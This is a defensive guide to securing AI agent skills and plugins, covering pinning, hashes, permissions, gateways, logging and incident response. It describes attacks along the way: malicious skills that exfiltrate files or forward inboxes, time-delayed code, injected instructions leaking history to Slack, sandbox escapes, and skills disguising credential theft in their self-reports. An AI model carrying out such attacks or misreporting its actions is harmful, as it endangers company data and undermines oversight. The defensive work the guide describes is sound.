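Anthropic's API lets developers upload skills for everyone in a shared workspace. An agent gets the latest version of a skill unless its request specifies a version. Anthropic warns that when no version is specified, an upload by anyone in the workspace immediately changes what production agents run. If 40 agents use the expense skill this way, one person with a stolen login could give all 40 new instructions before any reviewer saw them. A colleague could also change the instructions for all 40 by uploading an unfinished draft by mistake.

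Version pinning prevents this, but some pins are much stronger than others:

| What the agent asks for | What can change without a new approval |
|---|---|
| The latest version | Everything, at the next upload |
| A branch or tag in Git | The files, if someone moves the branch or tag |
| A version number | The files, if the registry lets publishers replace a release |
| A Git commit or a SHA-256 hash | Only what the skill fetches from elsewhere |

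A Claude Code marketplace can specify a commit for a plugin in Git. A commit is a recorded state of a repository, with an identifier that Git calculates from its contents. For a plugin in a zip file, the marketplace can specify a hash made with SHA-256, a widely used hash function. Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* says that Claude Code checks every download against this hash and refuses to install the plugin if the hash differs.

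The marketplace's own list of plugins has weaker protection, because Claude Code can tie the list to a branch or tag but not to a commit. Anyone who can edit the list can replace an approved hash with another. The company should therefore require a second person to approve each change to the list, as it does for the skills.

Checking a download does not protect the installed copy from later changes. Claude Code keeps plugins in the user's home folder, where another program running under the same login may be able to change them. The company could install a high-risk skill in the managed policy directory instead, provided only administrators can write to it. It could also have a separate program recheck the skill's hashes each time the agent starts.

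Anthropic advises treating every update as a new deployment with a full security review. Even a small change can matter a great deal, since the upload step in the attack on the expense skill was only one line. But a pinned agent also misses corrections. If version 1.0 leaks a password and the author fixes this in 1.1, the company remains exposed until it approves 1.1. It therefore needs a quick way to review urgent fixes or stop using the skill in the meantime.

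### What a skill fetches when it runs

A hash or signature covers a skill's instruction to read a web page but not the page itself. Whoever controls the page can change what the agent reads without altering the skill. The Moltbook skill, for example, downloads new instructions every few hours.

Packages can similarly bring in unreviewed code. If `totals.py` installs the newest version of a package each time it runs, the package's publisher can change what the script does. Most of the packages that Jia and colleagues traced came in through another skill, so a reviewer may not know about them. Claude Code also installs some of the Node.js packages that a plugin needs. If the plugin accepts a range of versions, two employees with the same approved plugin may get different code.

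One type of Claude Code plugin source runs a command on the user's computer to produce the plugin's files, and Claude Code repeats the command once per session to pick up changes. The plugin can therefore change after its marketplace entry has been approved. Administrators can block such sources with `disableCommandPluginSources`. Another setting, `disableSkillShellExecution`, stops Claude Code from running shell commands embedded in a skill's text, except in built-in skills and those that the company deploys through managed settings.

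Reviewers can close most of these gaps before approving a skill. They can ask the author to copy any web page the skill uses into its folder, pin each package to an exact version and hash, and take packages only from the company's own registry. Some skills need live data, such as the exchange rates in Maria's skill. Their scripts can accept only numbers in the expected range, so the outside service cannot send instructions to the agent.

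### When a name leads to the wrong source

Suppose a company keeps an internal package called `expense-tools` in its private registry. An employee asks for version 2.1, which the company has deleted. Some installers then try a public registry such as npm without telling the user. If an attacker has published a package there with the same name and version, the employee gets the attacker's code.

An attacker can succeed even if the private registry still has the package. Some installers check both the private and public registries and choose the highest version, so they will install an attacker's version 99 from the public one. Security researchers call this dependency confusion. Scripts written by models carry a similar risk, because models sometimes generate names of packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register a name that models often generate.

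When a Claude Code marketplace offers a plugin as an npm package, Claude Code downloads it from the computer's default registry, which Anthropic says is typically the public one, unless the marketplace entry names another. The entry can also accept a range of versions. For example, `^2.0.0` would allow any later release that begins with 2. Unlike an entry for a zip file, it has no field for a hash.

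The company should specify its private registry and one exact version in each entry, and configure the registry never to look elsewhere for internal names. For a high-risk plugin, a zip file with a SHA-256 hash is better.

Marketplace names can also cause confusion. Each Claude Code user can have only one marketplace with a given name, so adding a second replaces the first. Anthropic reserves its own marketplace names and blocks obvious imitations, but it does not reserve the names of its customers' marketplaces. The allowlist helps because it checks a marketplace's address instead of its name.

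An allowlist can still be too broad. The entry `acme-corp/*` accepts every repository that belongs to `acme-corp` on GitHub, so any employee who can create a repository there can also create an allowed marketplace. A rule that allows a company's entire internal Git server may also allow employees' personal projects. Listing each approved repository takes more work, but the list then matches what the company has reviewed.

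### Updating the expense skill

A company has approved version 1.0 of the expense skill and distributes it as a plugin in a zip file. Its marketplace entry contains the file's SHA-256 hash. The author then changes one line so that staff will always get the current expense policy:

```
1.0:  3. If a cost fits no category, read references/policy.md.
1.1:  3. If a cost fits no category, read
         https://policies.example.com/expenses.
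```

The author uploads the new zip file to the same address as the old one. What follows depends on the approved hash:

1. A new employee tries to install the skill. Claude Code downloads the file and finds that its hash does not match the one in the marketplace, so it refuses to install the plugin. Colleagues who already have version 1.0 can continue to use it.
2. The employee reports the error. The administrator could make it disappear by copying the new hash into the marketplace, but that would approve the update without a review. Instead, the administrator restores the old file and sends version 1.1 to the start of the vetting pipeline.
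3. The scanner reports the new web address. A reviewer finds that anyone in the personnel department can edit the page, so its text could change after approval and the hash would stay the same.
4. The author puts a current copy of the policy back in the skill's folder and submits this as version 1.2. It passes the scan, the tests and the review.
5. A second administrator checks the new hash and publishes it in the marketplace with the new version number.

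The version number matters in the last step because Claude Code uses it to decide whether a plugin has changed. If the administrator published the new hash but left the version at 1.0, existing users would keep the old copy and only new users would get the new one. The author has to change the number in the plugin's `plugin.json` file, because it overrides the number in the marketplace.

The company can prevent the failed installation by giving each version its own address. The author can then upload version 1.1 without replacing 1.0, and new employees can install the approved version during the review.

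### Withdrawing an approved version

A company may find a serious fault in a skill it has already approved. Removing the skill from the registry stops new installations from there, but copies on employees' computers may keep working.

The most direct way to block a plugin in Claude Code is to turn it off by name in the managed settings. Anthropic says this prevents its installation everywhere and hides it from the marketplace. Blocking the plugin's marketplace may not stop a copy that is already installed. Claude Code checks for blocked marketplaces when someone adds a marketplace and when it installs or updates a plugin, but the documentation does not list a check when an installed plugin loads.

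Deleting a tag in Git may have no effect either. If the marketplace entry specifies a commit, Claude Code can usually still fetch that commit after the tag is deleted, as long as it remains in the repository. This helps companies that rely on an old version, but an administrator who wants to remove one has to change the marketplace entry as well.

Anthropic recommends keeping the previous version of each skill so that a company can quickly return to it. Before switching back, the company should check that the older version does not have the same fault. It should also tell staff to close any session that has used the withdrawn skill, because turning off the plugin does not remove instructions already in the model's context.

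Good records make the remaining copies much easier to find. Trent recommends logging each time someone adds, changes or removes a skill, along with the skill's hash, source and approver. An administrator can use the hash to find identical copies under other names, but not edited copies. Trent also recommends removing unused skills every quarter, which leaves fewer to trace in an emergency.

### Testing whether blocking works

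A company can test its controls with a harmless skill that tells the agent to reply "blue heron" when someone asks for the test phrase. The tester should first load the skill on a computer without those controls and confirm that the agent gives this reply. Otherwise, the tester could mistake a badly written skill for a blocked one.

The tester then repeats the request on an ordinary employee's computer, in a new session for each route:

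| Test | Result if blocking works |
|---|---|
| Put the test skill in a code repository and open it | The agent does not know the phrase |
| Save the skill in the user's home folder | The agent does not know the phrase |
| Deliver the skill from an MCP server, and again through a connector | The agent does not know the phrase |
| Install the skill from an unapproved marketplace | The program refuses |
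| Change one character in an approved zip file | Installation fails |
| Add a file to a signed skill | Verification fails |
| Request an internal package version that does not exist | The installer reports an error and does not contact a public registry |
| Use a skill that breaks a registry policy | The registry blocks it, and a log of the chat shows none of its text |
| Start the agent with no network connection and no saved policy | The restrictions still apply, or the agent does not start |
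| Withdraw an approved skill | It does not load in a new session |

The tester should run these tests in every agent program the company allows, everywhere it runs, including cloud sessions. In Claude Code, `/status` shows which source of managed settings is in use and, in recent versions, which sources were skipped. `claude doctor` lists any invalid entries. These commands help explain why a test failed, but the tester still needs to run the tests.

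The company should also test that an approved skill loads and works normally on the same computer, since an agent that could not load any skills would pass nearly all of the other tests. It should repeat all the tests whenever it updates an agent program or changes how it delivers the settings.

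## Limiting and watching a skill after it loads

Once an agent loads an approved skill, the agent's permissions are usually the only remaining limit on what the skill can do, and they apply to the agent as a whole. According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), the skill inherits the shell, files, network access and credentials from the agent's existing session.

Suppose a finance agent has one skill that totals expenses, one that emails reminders and one that pays invoices. The agent must hold every permission that any of these skills needs, and each skill inherits all of them. The skill that only totals expenses can therefore also send email and make payments.

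Claude Code can isolate an agent's files and network access, but *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that someone has to turn this on. A skill runs with the user's privileges if there is no isolation, permission prompt or list of allowed tools.

### What "allowed-tools" does

A skill's author can add a line called `allowed-tools` to the top of SKILL.md:

```
---
name: expense-summary
description: Totals a month of staff expenses by category.
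allowed-tools: Read Bash(python *)
---
```

Under the Agent Skills specification, this field only pre-approves tools, and support for it may vary between agents. A reviewer could easily misread it as limiting the skill to reading files and running Python.

In Claude Code, the line removes a permission prompt without restricting any tools. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* explains that Claude can use the listed tools without asking the user during the turn that loads the skill. Every other tool remains available under the usual rules. The approval ends when the user sends another message. A Chinese-language copy of Anthropic's documentation still describes Claude as limited to the listed tools, so a company should check any internal guidance based on older text.

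The author of a skill can use the `allowed-tools` field to approve the skill's own actions. Claude Code applies this field even when it runs without a user in a folder that nobody has marked as trusted. It can also run shell commands embedded in SKILL.md before the model reads the file. Outside Claude Code's automatic approval mode, a command that would need the user's permission normally stops the skill from loading, but the author can pre-approve the command with `allowed-tools` in the same file.

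The company's rules still take priority if they block a tool or require a prompt. An administrator can also set `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, which makes recent versions of Claude Code ignore the field in skills from repositories and home folders.

Claude Code has another field, `disallowed-tools`, that does remove tools while a skill is active. It helps prevent honest mistakes but doesn't stop a malicious author, who can leave it out. It also expires at the user's next message, although the skill's instructions stay in the conversation. An administrator needs a permanent rule to block a tool that no skill should ever use.

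A company can test how another product treats `allowed-tools` by loading a harmless skill that lists one tool in that field but tells the agent to use two, both of which normally need approval. If the agent uses the listed tool without asking, the field pre-approves it. If the agent cannot use the other tool at all, the field restricts the agent to listed tools. If the agent asks for approval to use both, the product probably ignores the field.

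### Giving each class of skill its own agent

The company could instead split the finance agent into three agents, each with its own identity. The agent that totals expenses would have permission only to read them, so a malicious expense skill could not make a payment. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) recommends this separation between the permissions a skill requests and those the agent's host grants.

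Omar Shahine, a Microsoft employee, used this approach for a personal assistant built on OpenClaw. According to Microsoft, he started with three agents, each with its own security profile and tools, and had nine after eight weeks. One person could manage nine agents at home, but a company would also need an owner and a sponsor for each one. Grouping skills by the most harmful access they need keeps the number of agents down.

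The separation is weaker if the agents send free text to one another. An instruction hidden in an expense claim could pass from the agent that reads the claim to the agent that sends email. The email agent should accept only fixed fields, such as a staff number and a file name, and look up the recipient's email address itself.

Claude Code can run a skill in a subagent, a helper with its own context and tools. A skill's author can request this with the line `context: fork` and choose the type of subagent, which determines its tools. An administrator who wants a control that the author cannot change should define the subagent and assign the skills to it. The subagent still uses the same login and computer as the main agent, so running a skill this way does not replace a separate identity.

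A model should not set these permissions by itself. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites one study in which coding agents left out necessary permissions and included unnecessary ones, and another in which models gave subagents too much access to shared files.

Software can also work out permissions separately for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for permissions based on job roles because nobody could reset a person's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can compute the permissions when it assigns the work. An agent cannot misuse a credential it never receives, however capable it is, but it can still misuse the ones its task requires.

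Tasks that use several skills are harder. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) proposes that only the permissions shared by all the loaded skills should apply by default:

```
Ordinary inheritance:   N₁ ∪ N₂ ∪ N₃
Proposed default:       M₁ ∩ M₂ ∩ M₃
```

Each *M* is what one skill declares. The user must authorise anything that only some of the skills declare. This stops one skill from using another's access without the user's approval. It would also interrupt much ordinary work, since a skill that reads files and a skill that sends email may have no permission in common.

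### Permissions for each skill

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts Android's permission system to skills. Each skill has a manifest, a file that lists abilities such as reading files or posting to the web, with a rule to allow, confirm or deny each one. When the agent tries to use a tool, a hook compares the action with the manifest and blocks anything that is not listed. For shell commands, a small agent first works out what the command and its scripts would do.

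The team tested SkillGuard with 50 skills on three coding agents. Attacks that blended into a skill's normal instructions succeeded in 35.3% of runs without SkillGuard and 20.7% with it. For obvious attacks, the rate fell from 36.7% to 18.0%.

SkillGuard also blocked some legitimate work. Agents completed the user's task in 80.6% of runs, down from 87.1%. Codex accounted for the whole decline, with its completion rate falling from 97.6% to 78.0%. It also took nearly twice as long. The agents used 24.7% more text on average.

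The researchers approved every request for confirmation, which made the test harsher, since a careful user might have refused some. But they also made it easier by writing the manifests themselves, from harmless versions of the skills. A malicious author would declare whatever the attack needed, so a company that uses manifests should have its reviewers write or correct them during vetting.

Many successful attacks used permissions the skill needed anyway. One email skill told the agent to forward every message in the inbox to another address, which takes the same permissions as sending an ordinary email. Pan and colleagues suggest limiting the addresses a skill can contact. That limit would not have stopped an attack in which a document skill replaced politically sensitive words while editing a file.

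#### Comparing each action with the request

Whether an action is excessive can depend on the user's request. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, call an action over-privileged if the request does not authorise it or if the task would succeed without it. Their example is `deep-work`, a skill that records a user's working sessions. When someone asks for a graph of the past week, the skill also sends the report to an outside Telegram account and collects network settings and the user's command history.

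SkillScope maps the steps in a skill's text and scripts, generates requests that the skill should be able to handle, and replays them with the suspicious action removed. It found over-privileged behaviour in 6,590 of 68,312 public skills (9.6%). This figure includes careless design as well as attacks.

SkillScope then rewrites the skill so that the agent takes the action only when a request requires it. In tests, this reduced over-privileged actions by 88.56%, and the agents still completed all the legitimate tasks. A company could make these changes during vetting and approve the rewritten version. But rewriting a skill does not reduce the agent's permissions, so an attack that the tests never triggered would still have all of them.

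*Defense-as-Skill* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillSonar, a skill meant to catch such actions as they happen. It tells the agent to compare each sensitive action with the user's task, then continue, choose a narrower action or ask the user. With the model GLM-5, SkillSonar cut the success rate of attacks from 48.2% to 10.4%. For two families of attack that the team had not used to develop it, the rate fell from 60.6% to 11.5%.

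SkillSonar is easy to install because it requires no changes to the agent's software. However, agents tend to overlook it because it does not match any particular task, so a company must add a standing instruction to use it. The same model also reads SkillSonar and the malicious skill, and may follow the malicious one. SkillSonar is a reasonable extra layer for a company that already has firmer limits.

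#### Checking what leaves

Gao, Liu and He (2026), in *RuntimeTickets*, leave the decision to ordinary code instead. Before a task begins, the host specifies who should receive the result, how to check its contents and how much the agent may send. A language model links these conditions to lines in the skill, and the system fixes them in a "ticket" for that task and that exact version of the skill. Every outbound connection goes through a gate, which allows a send only if:

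```
recipient = the task's recipient
contents pass the task's check
amount already sent + this amount ≤ the task's limit
```

The gate does not read the skill's instructions, so a malicious skill cannot talk it into a different decision.

The team compared tickets with a fixed list of approved addresses on four combinations of agent and model. With no gate, attacks got data out in 27.5% of runs with malicious skills. The fixed list reduced this to 15.8%, and tickets reduced it to zero. Of the runs in which the agent tried to carry out the attack, the fixed list let 75% through because those attacks sent data to addresses already on the list. Tickets blocked no harmless runs, and the fixed list blocked 5.7%.

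Gao and colleagues also tested SkillGuard on Claude Code, where it let attacks through in 22.2% of runs. It checked whether the agent was allowed to run the command but not where the command sent the data.

Tickets are unlikely to work perfectly in daily use. The tests covered tasks with one recipient and a result that software could check, but much office work is less definite. The gate also checks only outgoing data, so it would not stop a skill from deleting files. In the tests, legitimate results were sent unencrypted, so the gate could read them, while the attacks used encryption. In a normal company both would be encrypted, and the gate would have to hold up legitimate work unless it had a way to read the contents.

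### Isolation and credentials kept outside

An isolated environment limits what a skill's scripts can access. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends a restricted view of the files, limited network access, controlled system settings and no credentials unless someone explicitly grants them. For the expense skill, a container could hold a copy of the skill, the October file and an empty folder for the result, with a gateway as its only connection to the network.

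The agent should be able to read the skill's folder but not write to it. *Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI* (2026) tested malicious skills whose code changes during execution. Preventing agents from modifying the code was an effective defence and did not make harmless skills less useful.

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a stricter environment in which a skill can reach only the resources it has declared. The skill could not reach an undeclared file, even one on the same machine. As with SkillGuard, somebody has to check that the declaration is reasonable.

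Isolation stops protecting the company if a skill can open an unrestricted shell, call a helper program outside the container or use an unfiltered network connection. Gao and colleagues cite a study in which OpenClaw, without added defences, resisted only 17% of attempts to escape its isolated environment. NemoClaw reduces the risk from unprotected helper programs by running the whole agent inside an isolated environment.

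Credentials are safer outside the container. In the expense example, the exchange would work like this:

1. The script asks the gateway for the October file without presenting a token.
2. The gateway checks the request, adds the agent's token and sends it to the document store.
3. The store returns the file to the gateway.
4. The gateway passes on the file and keeps the token.

A malicious script can still request anything the gateway allows. But it cannot steal the token and use it from another computer, so its access ends when the company stops the container. If the script had stolen a long-lived key, an attacker could keep using the key until someone noticed the theft and revoked it.

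The gateway also needs rules about where data may go. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) demonstrates an attack in which a hostile instruction in a GitHub issue was saved in an agent's conversation history and later returned to its context. The agent could both read the history and send Slack messages, which gave the attacker a way to extract the history. A rule against sending private conversations to Slack would have blocked that route without removing either permission.

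### Microsoft Scout

Microsoft Scout is an assistant built on OpenClaw that works in the background across email, calendars, files and chats. Microsoft's June 2026 announcement described nearly all the controls above. Scout would have its own Entra identity, use credentials limited to the task and reach only approved resources and destinations. Microsoft also said it would redact the credentials from logs.

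Microsoft says in a separate article that every package comes through a "curated, signed Microsoft supply chain" and that it treats Scout's container as untrusted. Identity, tokens and policy are outside the container. If the container enforced its own rules, a malicious skill that took control of it could switch them off.

As of June 2026, the documentation for the desktop preview described a less protected product. The two accounts may cover different parts of Scout, which runs both in the cloud and on the desktop.

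| Control | What Microsoft announced | What Microsoft documented for the desktop preview |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Scout has its own Entra identity | The employee signs in, and Scout can use what that employee's account can use |
| Skills and packages | Every package comes through a signed supply chain | Scout finds users' own skills automatically, and Microsoft does not validate them |
| Isolation | An untrusted container, with tokens and policy outside | A program on the employee's computer, with a workspace folder and rules for shell commands |
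| Sensitive actions | A person may have to approve them | Scout asks first, but the user can choose "Always allow" |
| Data leaving the company | Approved destinations only, with data-protection rules applied before sending | An administrator must accept that data may go to outside model services |

An employee can add a skill by saving a folder in `~/.copilot/skills/`, and Scout finds it at the start of the next conversation. Skills saved in another folder sync across the employee's devices. The signed supply chain therefore gives no assurance about a skill that an employee writes or copies from a public hub. Microsoft advises users to review the output of custom skills carefully.

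Suppose such a skill tells Scout to read a file and upload it. By default, Scout runs `cat` to read the file without asking, but requests approval for `curl`, which can send data over the internet. The employee could stop the attack by refusing. If they had already chosen "Always allow" for a matching `curl` command, however, Scout would upload the file without another prompt. Microsoft's list of content that Scout marks as untrusted includes emails, web pages and Teams messages, but not skills.

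Administrators have good control over who can use Scout. Microsoft requires a company to join Frontier, its early-access programme, set a policy in Intune and formally accept data being handled outside Microsoft 365. Each user also needs a GitHub Copilot licence. These requirements do not restrict which skills a user adds after signing in. A company that wants to try Scout could start with a small group, scan the skill folders on their computers, and check whether the logs show Scout's own identity or only the employee's.

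### What to log

After an incident, investigators need to know which agent acted, for whom, with which skill and on what data. A useful record of one action might look like this:

```
Time:          1 December 2026, 09:02:14
Session:       5f2c
Agent:         expense-agent-london
User:          none (scheduled task)
Skills loaded: expense-summary 1.3, hash 7e41...b9
Action:        upload, 3.1 MB
Data:          expenses-october.csv
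Destination:   files.example.com, account 88213
Decision:      allowed, destination on approved list
```

No single system normally records all of this. The document store records which agent requested a file but not which skill prompted the request. The agent's software records which skills it loaded but may not record what their scripts do. The gateway can record the upload. A shared session number lets an investigator match the three records.

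On some platforms, Microsoft's Agent 365 shows what an agent was asked, what it did, which models, tools and other agents it called, and whether it succeeded. Microsoft's description does not mention skill versions, so a company should check whether Agent 365 records them and keep a separate record if it doesn't.

The log should list every skill loaded during the session, not only the latest, because earlier skills' instructions can still influence the agent. In Claude Code, those instructions can remain after the program summarises a long conversation to save space, because it then adds recent skills back. When several skills are present, the log may show which ones could have caused an action but may not be enough to identify the one that did.

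An agent's own account of its work is poor evidence of what it did. Guo and colleagues found that malicious skills describe credential theft as "authentication setup" and file collection as "context synchronization". The log should therefore record the actual file and destination. It should leave out passwords and the full contents of documents, because someone could steal them from the log.

The company should keep the log where the agent cannot change it. RuntimeTickets links each authenticated record to the previous one, so deleting a record breaks the chain. In 8,400 checks of logs that the researchers had altered, cut short or replaced, the system never wrongly confirmed that a skill had followed its rules.

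### Restricting a risky agent but not its employee

Companies can use these records to judge whether an agent has become riskier. In November 2026, Microsoft began previewing a continuously updated risk assessment for agents, which administrators can see in Entra and Microsoft's other security products. If a company's conditional access rules block high-risk agents, an agent whose risk level rises to high can't get new tokens, but the tokens it already holds may remain valid.

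A company could respond to an agent's risk score in stages. At medium risk, a gateway might let the agent read files but require a person to approve anything it sends. At high risk, the company would block new tokens and stop the agent's container. This limits the disruption from a false alarm, such as when an expense agent reads far more files than usual at the end of the year. Risk scores are likely to miss an attack that resembles ordinary work, like a single upload to an approved service, so the agent still needs narrow permissions when its score is low.

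Cutting off the agent without affecting the employee depends on how the company registered it:

| How the agent gets access | What to restrict | Effect on the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Its own identity and permissions | The agent identity | None, apart from losing the agent |
| Its own identity, acting for an employee | The agent identity and the tokens it holds for the employee | Can keep working without the agent |
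| The employee's login | The login, or the program on the computer | Blocking the login locks out the employee |

Microsoft says its new controls for agents on employees' computers can restrict a risky agent without cutting off the employee's own access, which is less disruptive than blocking the whole device. But if a malicious skill has run under the employee's login, it may have copied saved passwords or browser sessions. The company then has to end those sessions and reset the passwords, even though this interrupts the employee's work. A spare computer and a quick way to verify the employee's identity can keep the interruption short.

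### When an approved skill turns out to be malicious

Suppose a company approved version 1.3 of the expense skill in November for its London, Paris and Madrid agents. The script contains code that doesn't run until December, and neither the scanner nor the reviewers noticed it. On 1 December at 09:00, the London agent loads the skill for a scheduled task, and the script begins copying expense files to the attacker's account on a file-sharing service. The company uses the same service to send reports to its auditors, so the gateway allows the uploads.

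At 09:20, the gateway reports an unusual amount of outgoing data. The security team should then act in this order:

1. **Stop the agents.** The team blocks new tokens for the London agent, cuts its network connection and pauses its container by 09:26. Pausing the container preserves evidence that deleting it would destroy. The log shows that Paris and Madrid use the same version, so the team disables the blueprint that the three agents share.
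2. **Block the skill.** An administrator withdraws version 1.3 and blocks its hash, so that nobody restarts the attack by running the task again.
3. **End every session that loaded it.** The skill's text is still in those conversations, and in Claude Code any hooks it started keep running for the rest of the session. For a skill synchronised from claude.ai, the administrator must turn it off there, because the next synchronisation would restore a deleted folder.
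4. **Find other copies.** The team searches the logs and computers for the hash, then looks for edited copies with a similar name or the same upload address.
5. **Work out what was taken.** Investigators compare the document store's log with the gateway's. If there are gaps, they should assume the attacker has everything that the agent could read and send.
6. **Replace exposed credentials.** The agent's token stayed outside the container, so the script could not copy it. Any password or key that was inside needs replacing.
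7. **Look for changes the skill left behind.** It may have added a hook, edited another skill or saved instructions in the agent's memory. The team rebuilds the container from a clean copy. If Claude Code ran the skill as a background subagent, its undo command may not restore the changed files, and the team will need another record of them, such as Git.
8. **Tell the people affected and restart.** The legal team decides whom the company must notify. The agents return with the last safe version of the skill, and the reviewers add a test that changes the computer's date.

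The first step comes before the investigation because each minute may cost the company more files. How many depends on the agent's permissions. If the script copies *r* files a minute for *t* minutes, and the agent can read *n* files, then:

```
Files lost ≤ the smaller of n and r × t
```

At 30 files a minute, the script could copy up to 780 files in the 26 minutes before the team stopped it:

| What the agent can read | Most files lost by 09:26 | Most files lost in a full day |
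|---|---|---|
| The October file only | 1 | 1 |
| The London expenses folder, with 12 files | 12 | 12 |
| The whole finance store, with 4,000 files | 780 | 4,000 |

If the agent had access to only one folder, it could lose all 12 files in less than a minute, so even a very quick response would save little. But it could not lose more than those 12, even if nobody noticed until the next day. If it had access to the whole finance store, a quick response would save at least 3,220 files, but the up to 780 files lost before then might include the payroll.

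The number of files measures only what the attacker could copy. If the agent could also change expense claims, the company would have to check every claim it had edited since loading version 1.3. If it could make payments, the possible loss would depend on the payment limit and on whether a person had to approve each payment. The company should work out these limits before it approves a skill, while it can still reduce the agent's access.
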